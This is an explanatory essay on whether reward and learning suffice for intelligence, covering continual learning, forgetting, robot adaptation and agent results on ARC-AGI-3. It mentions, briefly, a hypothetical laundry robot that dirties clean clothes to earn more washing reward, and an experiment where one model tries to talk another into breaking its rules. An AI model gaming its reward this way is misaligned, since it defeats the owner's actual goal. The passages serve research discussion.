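Their argument starts from the demands of a rich environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. Some of the knowledge an animal needs must be innate. A newborn gazelle, for example, has to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. But no brain could hold the details of every possible life in advance. An early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and so might have faced polar bears or lions and built with ice or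 mud. The agent therefore has to learn the details that apply to its own life. Silver and his co-authors conclude that if an agent keeps adjusting its behaviour to gain more reward, it must eventually acquire every ability that its environment repeatedly demands.

One of their examples extends this to shaping the environment. In it, an agent receives one point for every round pebble it collects. It would first need to recognise pebbles and find beaches. To do very well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent machinery, or found a company. Nobody would have to program it to change its environment, because changing the environment is a good way to get pebbles.

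If this is right, premise 1 could be true and learning could still be enough for intelligence, since adaptation and shaping would be results of learning. AlphaGo Zero never shaped anything because Go offers neither the means nor a reward for doing so. That limitation would come from the setting people chose for it, and a similar learner in a richer environment could learn to shape it.

Silver and colleagues attach conditions that make their argument a poor defence of AI systems as people usually deploy them. They say an agent must keep learning, because over a long life it will meet more situations than anyone could prepare it for. They doubt that a fixed collection of data can replace learning from experience, since even a huge record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. They also call their claim about reinforcement learning a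 conjecture and do not guarantee how quickly an agent would acquire any ability.

Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, replied within months in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*. He first objects that the hypothesis is circular. Silver and his co-authors describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence as maximising reward. Roitblat compares them to the student in Molière's play who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The objection is fair as far as the definition goes, but it does not apply to the prediction that an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would learn to quarry. That prediction could be false, and someone could test it in a simulated world.

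Roitblat's second objection is that reward only selects among behaviours that are already available. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. In evolution, mutation and recombination supply the variants that selection works on, and in AI the program's designers supply the actions. He points out that AlphaZero never had to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that it could not pile the stones up or throw the board on the floor. He thinks a general intelligence would have to work out its own way of representing a problem, and that so far human designers have always done this.

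The selection argument is correct about basic actions such as digging, which Rosie could never learn. It is less convincing about behaviour made up of many actions, because a few simple actions can combine into plans that nobody supplied. AlphaGo Zero chose every move from a fixed list and still found corner sequences that human players had not known. How much reward can produce therefore depends heavily on the basic actions available. An agent that can type into a computer can, in principle, write any program, whereas one limited to Go moves can only play Go.

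Other replies accept that reward is important but dispute its form. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reject the assumption that a single number can represent it. Chen worries about agents that satisfy the reward in perverse ways, and imagines a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes to earn more reward by washing them. The robot is shaping its environment to serve its goal, which fits the earlier definition. Chen takes its behaviour as evidence against equating intelligence with reward, though one could equally say that the robot is clever and its owner chose the wrong reward.

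Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, has since used the argument against language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he complained that these models do not learn from experience, by which he means acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. They learn from text that people wrote, a kind of training data that Sutton says is never available in ordinary life. He argued that nothing in the model changes when a user's reply differs from what it would have predicted. He also said that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence" and that predicting the next word does not count as a goal, because the prediction has no effect on the world.

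Patel objected that models sometimes abandon a failing approach to a mathematics problem and try another, which looks like learning within a single task. He added that developers train language models with reinforcement learning on problems that have correct answers, which gives the models a goal in Sutton's sense. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considered mathematics a special case because the consequences of a mathematical step can be computed, while those of an action in the world have to be learned. He said a worker has to learn the habits of particular clients and colleagues on the job, and the world is too big for anyone to teach all of that in advance.

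His strictest claim, that nothing changes when a model meets something unexpected, is true of the model's weights but not of its behaviour. As Patel's example shows, what the model has just read affects what it does next. The open question between them is whether such changes can go far enough and last long enough.

Sutton and the critics of AlphaGo Zero reach similar conclusions from opposite starting points. He thinks AI went wrong by learning too little from experience, and AlphaZero is one of his favourite examples of learning from it properly. When Patel remarked that DeepMind's method had to train a separate system for each game, Sutton answered that its developers had not tried to build one agent for all of them. He sees chess and video games as different situations in the one world an agent lives in, so moving between them is part of the same lifelong learning and needs no separate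 ability to adapt. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), a recording of one of his talks, presents this kind of learning as the next stage of AI after training on human data.

### Four thought experiments

The dispute involves three general claims: that learning is enough for intelligence, that adapting to and shaping an environment are enough, and that intelligence requires learning that lasts beyond the task that produced it. Four cases, two real and two imaginary or idealised, raise doubts about these claims.

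In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses as well as a person. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length in a lookup table. Whatever the other speaker types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints its next line. The table would be far too large to build, but Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. He concluded that the machine has no intelligence despite its perfect answers, and therefore that intelligence depends on how something produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

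The table could contain actions as well as sentences. Suppose the robot Rosie looks up each action in a table with an entry for every possible history of observations. If her ball has been replaced by a larger one, the entry is to kick from further away. If she has a spade, the entry is to dig a slope. Her behaviour changes when the world changes, and her performance recovers without anyone redesigning her, so judged from outside she both adapts to her environment and shapes it. If Block is right that a lookup table is not intelligent, adapting and shaping are not enough for intelligence. Anyone who calls the table intelligent must instead give up the claim that intelligence requires lasting learning, because the table's entries never change.

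Legg and Hutter's definition places no restrictions on an agent's inner workings, so this machine would get a high Υ if its table of good responses were large enough. It would not count as intelligent under Wang's definition, because its ability is constant, or under Chollet's, because its programmers prepared it for everything and no task is new to it.

Henry Molaison, an American who had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, is an approximate real case of a person who forms no new lasting memories. After the surgery he could hold a conversation and scored above average on intelligence tests, but he forgot new events within minutes. He did keep one kind of learning. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over several days although he did not remember having practised.

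Someone who has lost that ability too could still follow an argument, solve an unfamiliar puzzle and change her mind when a first attempt fails, but an hour later she would retain none of it. Almost everyone would call her intelligent. If they are right, a person can be intelligent without still being able to learn anything lasting. Intelligence may still require lasting learning in the past, because she draws on what she learned before her injury.

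She resembles a language model with frozen weights, which also relies on earlier learning and can use new material only while it is at hand. People who regard her as intelligent cannot deny that such a model is intelligent merely because its weights do not change. They can still point out that her loss is serious, since she could not learn a new job and someone would have to explain her surroundings to her again every day.

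A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. If someone opens a window in winter, it runs the heating for longer to bring the temperature back up. In a minimal way, it adapts to its environment and shapes it to meet a goal, yet hardly anyone thinks it is intelligent. It counts against the same claim as Block's table, but unlike the table, it is real and inexpensive.

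A defender of premise 1 could reply that a thermostat influences its environment far too little, but this requires some way of measuring influence. They could also reply, as Wang would, that a thermostat's responses are built in, whereas intelligent adaptation comes from the system's own experience. But this second reply brings learning back in as the difference between a thermostat and an intelligent being.

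Evolution accumulates improvements through natural selection over very long periods. It has produced eyes, wings and sonar, adapted species to ice ages, and given rise to species, such as beavers, that rebuild their surroundings. If learning means any lasting improvement that results from what happened before, evolution learns. But evolution is not an agent, because it doesn't receive observations and choose actions. If evolution is not intelligent, then learning in this broad sense is not enough for intelligence, and neither are adapting to an environment and shaping it.

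Researchers deal with evolution in different ways. Wang excludes it because mutations arise regardless of experience and selection acts on them only afterwards. Silver and his co-authors allow that reproductive success can be seen as a reward signal that shaped the brains animals are born with, and they attribute the rest to learning within a lifetime. Roitblat notes that selection rewards genes and that genes cannot be intelligent. These views suggest adding the condition that the learning must belong to an agent. But Rosie is an agent that learns, and all she can do is walk up to a ball and kick it. Hassabis's claim withstands these cases only because he means a much more demanding kind of learning, one that works in any domain.

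None of the four cases tests whether shaping the environment is necessary for intelligence. Someone who is completely paralysed and can only watch and think can change almost nothing around her, but she is no less intelligent for it. A critic can reply that she has the ability but lacks the means, and would reshape her surroundings if her body allowed it. The same reply can be made for AI systems. Before concluding that a program cannot shape its environment, we would have to check whether people ever gave it any actions that could.

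### Setting the word aside

Wang and Chen both borrow a method for such disputes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that a proposed definition of a vague everyday word should be judged by whether it stays reasonably close to ordinary use and is exact, simple and useful for further research, not by whether it is right or wrong. He had faced a similar dispute over "probability", and noticed that people were often discussing two different things: how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. According to Chen, Carnap concluded that no single broader concept covers both.

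"Intelligence" also seems to have two uses. Sometimes it means how well a system performs across many situations, and sometimes how well it improves when it meets new ones. The woman with no lasting memory can still do many things well but has lost much of her ability to improve, while a newborn baby can do very little but learns a great deal. AlphaGo Zero improved enormously at one game during training, then played it superbly without improving further. Hassabis and the critics could both accept that description and still disagree about whether to call the system intelligent.

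Silver and his co-authors would still disagree with Roitblat about what AI systems can become. When an environment changes in ways their designers did not plan for, today's systems may be unable to recover without the designers' help, keep what they have learned, or change the environment to suit their goals. If so, Silver and his co-authors expect that continued learning in richer environments would supply the missing abilities, while Roitblat expects that people would have to design them in.

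## What adaptation means and why trained networks often stop adapting

People who say that an AI system adapts may mean any of five things. The system may respond to an unfamiliar input in a way that training has already fixed. It may change its behavior based on earlier parts of its current input. It may use notes from previous sessions. It may update its weights while in use. Or its developer may retrain it and release a new version.

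| Kind of adaptation | What changes | How long the change lasts | Who or what does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response to a new input | Only the output | As long as the input does | Training or programming, beforehand |
| Change within the current input | The network's internal activity | Until the material drops out of the input | The trained network |
| Notes between sessions | Text, code or rules stored outside the network | Until something deletes or overwrites them | The model and its harness |
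| Weight updates during use | Some or all of the weights | Until later updates overwrite them | A learning algorithm running in deployment |
| Retraining | All the weights, often in a new network | Until the next version | The developer's staff |

Retraining does not count as adaptation under the definition given earlier, because people carry out the redesign. A fixed response can count, since Block's lookup table would restore Rosie's performance without any of its entries changing. But critics who ask for adaptation usually want a change that comes from the system's own experience. Such a change can occur within the input, in notes or in the weights.

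*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models and agents learn, describes a trade-off among keeping information in a model's input, in notes and in its weights. Adding material to the input is fast and takes little computation, but the input has a length limit and models use long inputs unevenly. Changing the weights takes the most computation and gives the most stable recall. Notes fall between the two. For example, an agent called Voyager writes programs for tasks it has mastered and stores them in a library for later use. However, an agent that relies on notes must find the right one at the right moment. A summary can also omit the reason for an earlier decision, and the agent may then undo a hard-won improvement.

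### Robots with damaged legs

A robot that breaks a leg is a good test of these distinctions, because the change is abrupt and walking speed is easy to measure. The agent here is the control program, so the robot's legs are part of its environment.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that learned to walk again after the researchers shortened, disconnected or removed some of its legs. Each gait was a set of 36 numbers controlling 18 motors, which gives far too many combinations to try on a damaged robot. Before the damage, the researchers therefore classified gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, and searched in simulation for the fastest gait of each type. The search tried 40 million gaits in about two weeks on one computer and produced a map of roughly 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each.

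When the damaged robot slowed down, it tried the most promising gait on the map, measured its real speed and corrected the predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait that relies on a missing leg, but the robot reaches only 0.05. The algorithm subtracts part of this 0.25 shortfall from the predictions for other gaits, depending on how similar they are to the one tested. For a gait with a similarity of 0.8, the prediction falls by 0.20, from 0.28 to 0.08. A gait that hardly uses the missing leg has a similarity near zero, so its prediction stays at 0.25 metres per second and it becomes the next candidate. The robot stops searching once it measures a speed above 90% of the best prediction left on the map.

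Recovery typically took about a minute and eight trials. With one leg missing, the robot reached 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 when it used a standard hand-designed gait.

This recovery comes closest to note-keeping, because the robot revised its stored predictions while the gaits stayed the same. The robot did adapt, since nobody had prepared a plan for each injury or told it what was broken. But it could only choose from gaits already on the map. When Cully and colleagues ran a standard search directly on the 36 numbers, without the map, it found no gait that worked. The quick recovery therefore depended on two weeks of earlier computation, and on people who had chosen how to classify gaits and what to count as success. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) builds on this approach for a robot that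 nobody resets between trials, so each trial starts from wherever the last one left it.

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) describes a newer controller that recovers without a map or any change to its weights. The researchers trained one network in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The network receives no description of the body it controls and has to infer what the body is like from how it responds to commands. When the researchers locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after two or three seconds, although the training had included no three-legged robots. When they locked the wheels of another robot, it began to walk, and when they unlocked them, it went back to rolling. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first trial, but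 the network kept a record of the fall in its input, and by the third trial the robot was walking steadily.

LocoFormer adapts its behaviour using only its current input, which covers about the last 18 seconds at most. That is enough while the damage lasts, because a locked knee affects every stride. Afterwards it retains nothing from the experience, so a robot that damaged the same knee every week would have to adapt from scratch each time.

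In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) let robots update their weights instead. Their system includes a world model, a network that predicts the robot's next observations and rewards. If the prediction errors move more than three standard deviations from their running average, training restarts automatically on new data. In one simulation, they cut the speed of the three motors in one hind leg of a four-legged robot to a third. On average the gait steadied after about four minutes, although in one run the training never settled. They also moved a model car from simulation to a real track, where its driving steadied after about eight minutes. Later they put socks on its rear wheels to make them slip, and the car learned to drive slightly slower.

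These changes can outlast the situation that caused them. But Domberg and Schildbach deliberately discard experience from before each change because it may no longer be true, so the robot may lose its old skill. They also acknowledge that a robot learning this way must repeat a mistake several times before it can avoid it, which usually rules out this kind of learning in the real world.

### Why learning something new can erase something old

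Most deployed networks do not update their weights. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) explain that continuing to train a finished network on new data usually works badly, because the new data affect it either too much or too little. Developers who have a lot of new data therefore tend to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data combined, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

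One danger of continued training is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task abruptly destroys performance on an old one. An invented network with only two weights, u and v, shows how this happens. Suppose its errors on two tasks are

Task A: 10(u − 1)² + 0.1v²

Task B: (u + v − 3)²

Training on task A brings u to 1 and v to 0, where the error on A is zero. Training then moves to task B, and the data for A are no longer available. The error on B starts at 4. Raising either weight reduces it equally, so ordinary training raises both by 1. The error on B falls to zero, but the error on A rises to 10.1 because A is very sensitive to u. Leaving u at 1 and raising v to 2 would also have solved B, with an error of only 0.4 on A, but nothing in the training on B favoured that solution.

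Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation. It ties each weight to its old value with a kind of spring, which is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. Training on task B then minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is a weight, and θ*ᵢ is its value after training on task A. Fᵢ estimates how important the weight is to task A from how sharply task A's error rises when the weight changes, and λ sets how much task A counts overall. In the example, F is 20 for u and 0.2 for v, and λ is 1.

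| Training on task B | u | v | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet started | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| Ordinary training | 2.00 | 1.00 | 10.10 | 0.00 |
| Equally stiff springs (F = 20 for both) | 1.17 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 2.78 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.02 | 1.80 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in full-sized networks. They trained networks on a series of tasks, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Networks trained in the ordinary way forgot the earlier tasks. Holding every weight equally close to its old value prevented the network from learning the later tasks properly, while elastic weight consolidation did well on both. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in sequence. An ordinary agent never managed more than one game at a time, but an agent trained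 with elastic weight consolidation learned several. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

Large language models also forget. Hou and colleagues cite research in which knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as models were trained on one set of instructions after another. Among models of 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones declined more. In other work they survey, mixing a little of the old text into the new training data and adjusting the learning rate kept forgetting close to negligible in models of up to 10 billion weights. They also report that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs, tends to cause less forgetting than training on examples from elsewhere, because it changes the model's behaviour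 less.

### Why networks can lose the ability to learn

A network may also become worse at learning anything new, whether or not it remembers its old tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues tested for it by giving image-recognition networks thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The tasks stayed equally difficult on average, so a falling score meant the network was losing its ability to learn.

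The networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about the same as or worse than a linear network, a much simpler design with no intermediate layers. This pattern appeared across many network designs and training settings.

In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then five more at a time until there were 100. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds the network fell behind one trained from scratch on the same images. By the end, it was 5% less accurate than the network trained from scratch. Old images stayed in the training data, so forgetting cannot explain the difference.

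They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every attempt. Loss of plasticity can therefore occur even when the environment stays the same. A learning agent's behaviour keeps changing, which changes the data it learns from.

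In the failing networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input, others had become near copies of each other, and the weights had often grown large. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least useful units during training. A unit's usefulness is a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A reset unit receives new random incoming weights, while its outgoing weights start at zero so that it does not disturb what the network already does. The algorithm then does not reset it again for a set number of updates. In a layer of 512 units, the algorithm reset about one unit every 200 updates.

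This kept the image networks learning for thousands of tasks, and together with a small penalty on large weights it kept the ant walking. Sometimes the penalty alone was enough. Dohare and colleagues conclude that loss of plasticity comes from the standard training methods, not from neural networks themselves. Their results therefore give much more support to critics who say networks can't keep adapting under these methods than to those who say they never can.

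Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of eight languages in turn, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its errors fell.

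The two smallest models became worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. The larger ones improved at first, because knowing other languages helped, and declined later. For a model with 83 million weights, the decline began after the seventh cycle. It began later in larger models, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the time before it started. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found loss of plasticity when the mix of languages stayed constant. Widely used language models are far larger than any of these, so the experiment doesn't establish when, or whether, the problem would affect them in practice.

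Resetting a network to random weights restores its ability to learn but erases its knowledge. In tests on language models, *FIRE* (2026) finds that the loss outweighs the benefit, and that a partial reset balances the two better.

### When the best agents never stop learning

Not every task requires continued learning. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, gives checkers as an example. A program has solved the game completely, so further learning could not improve the program's results.

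Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, use this difference to define the subject. A problem belongs to continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning. To make this exact, they describe learning as a search through a set of possible behaviours called a basis, written Λ_B. Rosie's basis could contain every fixed rule that assigns an action to each distance from the ball. While she learns, she switches from one rule to another. She has stopped learning if, from some moment on, she behaves for ever exactly as one of those rules prescribes. An agent "never reaches" the basis if no possible course of events leads it to settle in this way. The formal condition is then

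Every agent in Λ* never reaches Λ_B, where Λ* = arg max v(λ, e) over all λ in Λ

Here λ is an agent, Λ is the set of agents the designer could build, e is the environment and v measures performance. Λ* is the set of agents that perform best in that environment.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with ten small worlds that have different rules and rewards, each with its own best policy. At every step, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that another world replaces the current one without notice to the agent. They compared two agents that learned tables of values, as Rosie did. The first always gave new experience the same influence on its table, while the second gradually reduced that influence to zero. The first agent earned more reward on average over 250 runs.

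This definition is looser than the earlier description of continual learning because it does not require an agent to keep its old skills. An agent that relearned each of the ten worlds from scratch every time would qualify as a continual learner. An agent that switched pointlessly between two rules forever would also qualify, although it would not be among the best agents.

Whether an agent has stopped learning also depends on the basis. If LocoFormer's basis is all possible settings of its weights, it stopped learning when training ended. If the basis is a set of fixed gaits, LocoFormer keeps searching, because it changes its gait in response to its recent history. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that the agent's design and the available computing power usually suggest a sensible basis. Dupoux and two colleagues claim that deployed models learn "essentially nothing",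 which is correct if learning means searching through weights, but not if it means searching through behaviours.

Behdin and colleagues argue that most deployed systems resemble the ten worlds more than they resemble checkers. They give four reasons why conditions change after deployment:

- The system's own actions alter its situation. When a ride-hailing service assigns a driver to a passenger, for example, it also moves the driver to another part of the city.
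- Outside conditions change as seasons pass, machines wear out and markets shift.
- People change the goal, perhaps because of a new safety rule or business priority.
- Situations arise that the training never included, because the world is too complex for any agent to represent in full.

They conclude that a system should keep learning if it still receives a reliable measure of its success, such as whether customers accept its suggestions.

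Developers also have good reasons to freeze a trained system. Engineers can test a fixed system thoroughly before release and record its failures, whereas a system that updates itself can drift from the version they tested. Feedback may be rare, late or wrong, and a robot with a worn sensor could learn bad habits from faulty readings. A system that learns in use also needs computing power for training as well as for its ordinary work. Developers can also point out that regular retraining already keeps their products up to date.

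Behdin and colleagues reply that retraining leaves people to decide when and how the system changes, and performance can decline until they act. On safety, they argue that a frozen system in a changing world either deteriorates or needs human intervention, and that both are risky. That is true, but this doesn't show that automatic updates would be safer. They themselves advise engineers to monitor a learning system constantly and keep a fallback policy ready in case it misbehaves.

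### Systems that update their weights in use

Behdin and colleagues report that most providers of large language models train on static datasets and release new models every few months. They describe two commercial systems that learn from use much more quickly. Cursor Tab, which suggests changes to a programmer's code, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers use reinforcement learning on data from these requests and release new versions throughout the day. After each release, it takes them about two hours to get the data for the next update. With this method, Cursor Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021, Lyft introduced an algorithm that matches drivers to passengers and updates its estimates as outcomes arrive. Lyft's researchers credit it with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

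Cursor Tab falls between a model that updates its weights during use and one that is retrained afterward. It trains on new data from its users, and its weights change within hours, but the company's engineers run the process and decide what counts as success. It is an exception to the claim that AI models stop learning once people start using them, though in a narrow task with plentiful feedback.

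Several research methods aim to do the same for language models more generally. One, called LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of additional ones. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRA in a prototype that stores a model's recent interactions, trains the extra weights on them in the background and loads the result while the model is running. The prototype ran the model on one powerful graphics card and trained it on a second.

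In one test, Qwen3-8B, a small model, had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The other model changed its tactics as Qwen3-8B improved. Without any adaptation, Qwen3-8B followed the rules in 27.2% of cases. Adding examples from earlier conversations to its input did not help (24.1%). With the best of three methods for updating its weights, the rate rose to 75.2%, and Qwen3-8B also forgot less of what it had learned earlier than it did with examples in its input.

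The advantage is large, but the test covered only one small model and one kind of task, and rewards came from an automatic checker. The final score also included conversations like those the model had already practised on. On conversations it had not yet reached, the best method averaged 61.2%, compared with 28.3% for putting examples in the input. Training could also become unstable. With a simpler update method, reusing each experience for up to 25 updates improved the results, but allowing up to 50 made performance collapse.

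Hou and colleagues describe two methods that need no outside reward. In test-time training, an algorithm adjusts part of the network to predict each next word while the model reads a long text. This stores earlier parts of the text in the weights, so the model need not keep all of it in its input. The other method, TTRL, has the model answer a question several times, treats the most common answer as correct and trains the model towards it. This can improve performance without human labels, but when the most common answer is wrong, the training strengthens the error. Hou and colleagues also describe SKILL0, which uses reinforcement learning to build a library of notes on skills outside the model and later trains selected skills into the weights.

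## How well language-model agents adapt to unfamiliar and changing tasks

According to Premise 3, other AI systems resemble AlphaGo Zero, which learned only inside a setting that people had fixed. Language-model agents are the most important systems to check this premise against. An agent combines a language model, usually with frozen weights, and a harness that lets the model act. In 2026, researchers tested agents on games without instructions and on series of jobs whose rules changed partway through. The best agents mastered the games within six months, but agents did much worse on the changing jobs.

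### What happens in a single session

Suppose an agent starts a puzzle game it has never seen. The game is invented, but the agent works as Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*.

The harness sends the model general instructions, the current screen as a grid of numbers, and a list of permitted actions. The model replies with a few lines of reasoning and a request to press "up" three times. The harness carries out the presses and adds the resulting screens to the model's input. They show a blue block moving up twice and then stopping at a grey line. The model infers that grey lines block movement, so it tries another direction. Its weights have not changed, but it acts differently because its input now includes the result of its own experiment.

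The model's input is limited in size, and a game can produce a lot of data. A 64-by-64 screen contains 4,096 numbers, so 300 moves produce more than a million. The agent also keeps notes in files. Frieder's agent records the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out, and short programs it can reuse. In the invented game, one of these programs might find a route around the grey lines. When the input is full, the harness starts a new one, and the model reads the files to continue the game, without anything it noticed but did not write down.

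The model does not change during a session, so the agent has to learn the same game again next time unless the harness keeps the files containing its notes. The notes help if the game is the same, but in another game the grey lines might be doors, and the old rule would mislead the agent.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the test built on Chollet's idea of intelligence, consists of unfamiliar games. At each step, an agent receives a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). It gets no rules, no stated goal, no list of objects and no reward for partial progress. It has to find out what it controls, what each action does and what completes a level. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the test, keeps a set of games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. People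 can solve every game.

The score compares the number of actions an agent uses on each level with the number people needed when they first played it. An agent gets 100% only if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. An agent that scores 60% may therefore have finished more than 60% of the games, but with wasted moves. An agent that tries every action until something works loses points, in keeping with Chollet's emphasis on efficiency.

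Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low, with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score on hidden games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set the record. In September, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9% with an adapter suited to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the foundation's results released on 4 December.

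| 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of game levels. ARC Prize found that the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves. AlphaGo Zero, by comparison, needed millions of practice games to master Go, whose rules it was given.

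The comparison favors Astra in one respect, because a language model has already had an enormous amount of training. Hiding the games prevents developers from training on those games, but not on similar ones. One of Frieder's entries for ARC-AGI-3 used weights trained beforehand with reinforcement learning, though never on the test games. Frieder's best entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model, a single graphics card and no internet access.

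The games also leave out some of what critics mean by adaptation. People wrote each game's rules and winning condition, even if they did not tell the agent what these were. The score also does not depend on remembering one game while playing another.

### Whether the model or the harness adapts

The two columns of scores differ because the harnesses preserve different information between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

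凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) summarises two objections OpenAI made in July to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind those moves, and had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, or about 42 screens at one character per cell.

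When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of truncating it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels with the two changes.

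Zeng and colleagues got a much higher score from the same model, Sol, without changing its weights. Their harness, Schema, has the model decide which parts of the screen are objects, write the game's mechanism as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves using the program. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. This score is somewhat inflated because the researchers took every game that had scored below 80, reran it at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

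| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness, July 2026 | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, history condensed | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Astra's 99.9% depended on both the model and the harness, although the title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) attributes it to the harness alone. In December, three models scored 49.8%, 70.3% and 81.2% with the same standard harness, so the model clearly matters. Sol scored only 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and its history condensed, whereas Astra scored almost 100% on hidden games with a harness that did much the same.

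With the standard harness, which discarded earlier thinking, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at the medium reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum, probably because extra thinking on each move made up for some of what was lost. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards.

Harnesses also differ in how much human problem-solving they contain. An adapter that only preserves the model's own reasoning contains no advice about how to play. Schema supplies a method, and Roitblat could reasonably object that people again chose how the machine should represent its problem. Schema's designers could also study the public games while they built it. But the method is general, and the model still had to discover the rules of each game.

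Premise 3 applies to the whole agent, meaning the model and its harness together. Judged as a whole, the best agents adapt to unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. Dupoux and two colleagues are right that the model itself learns nothing lasting from playing, but this makes little practical difference to an agent playing a single game.

### A database whose tables change halfway

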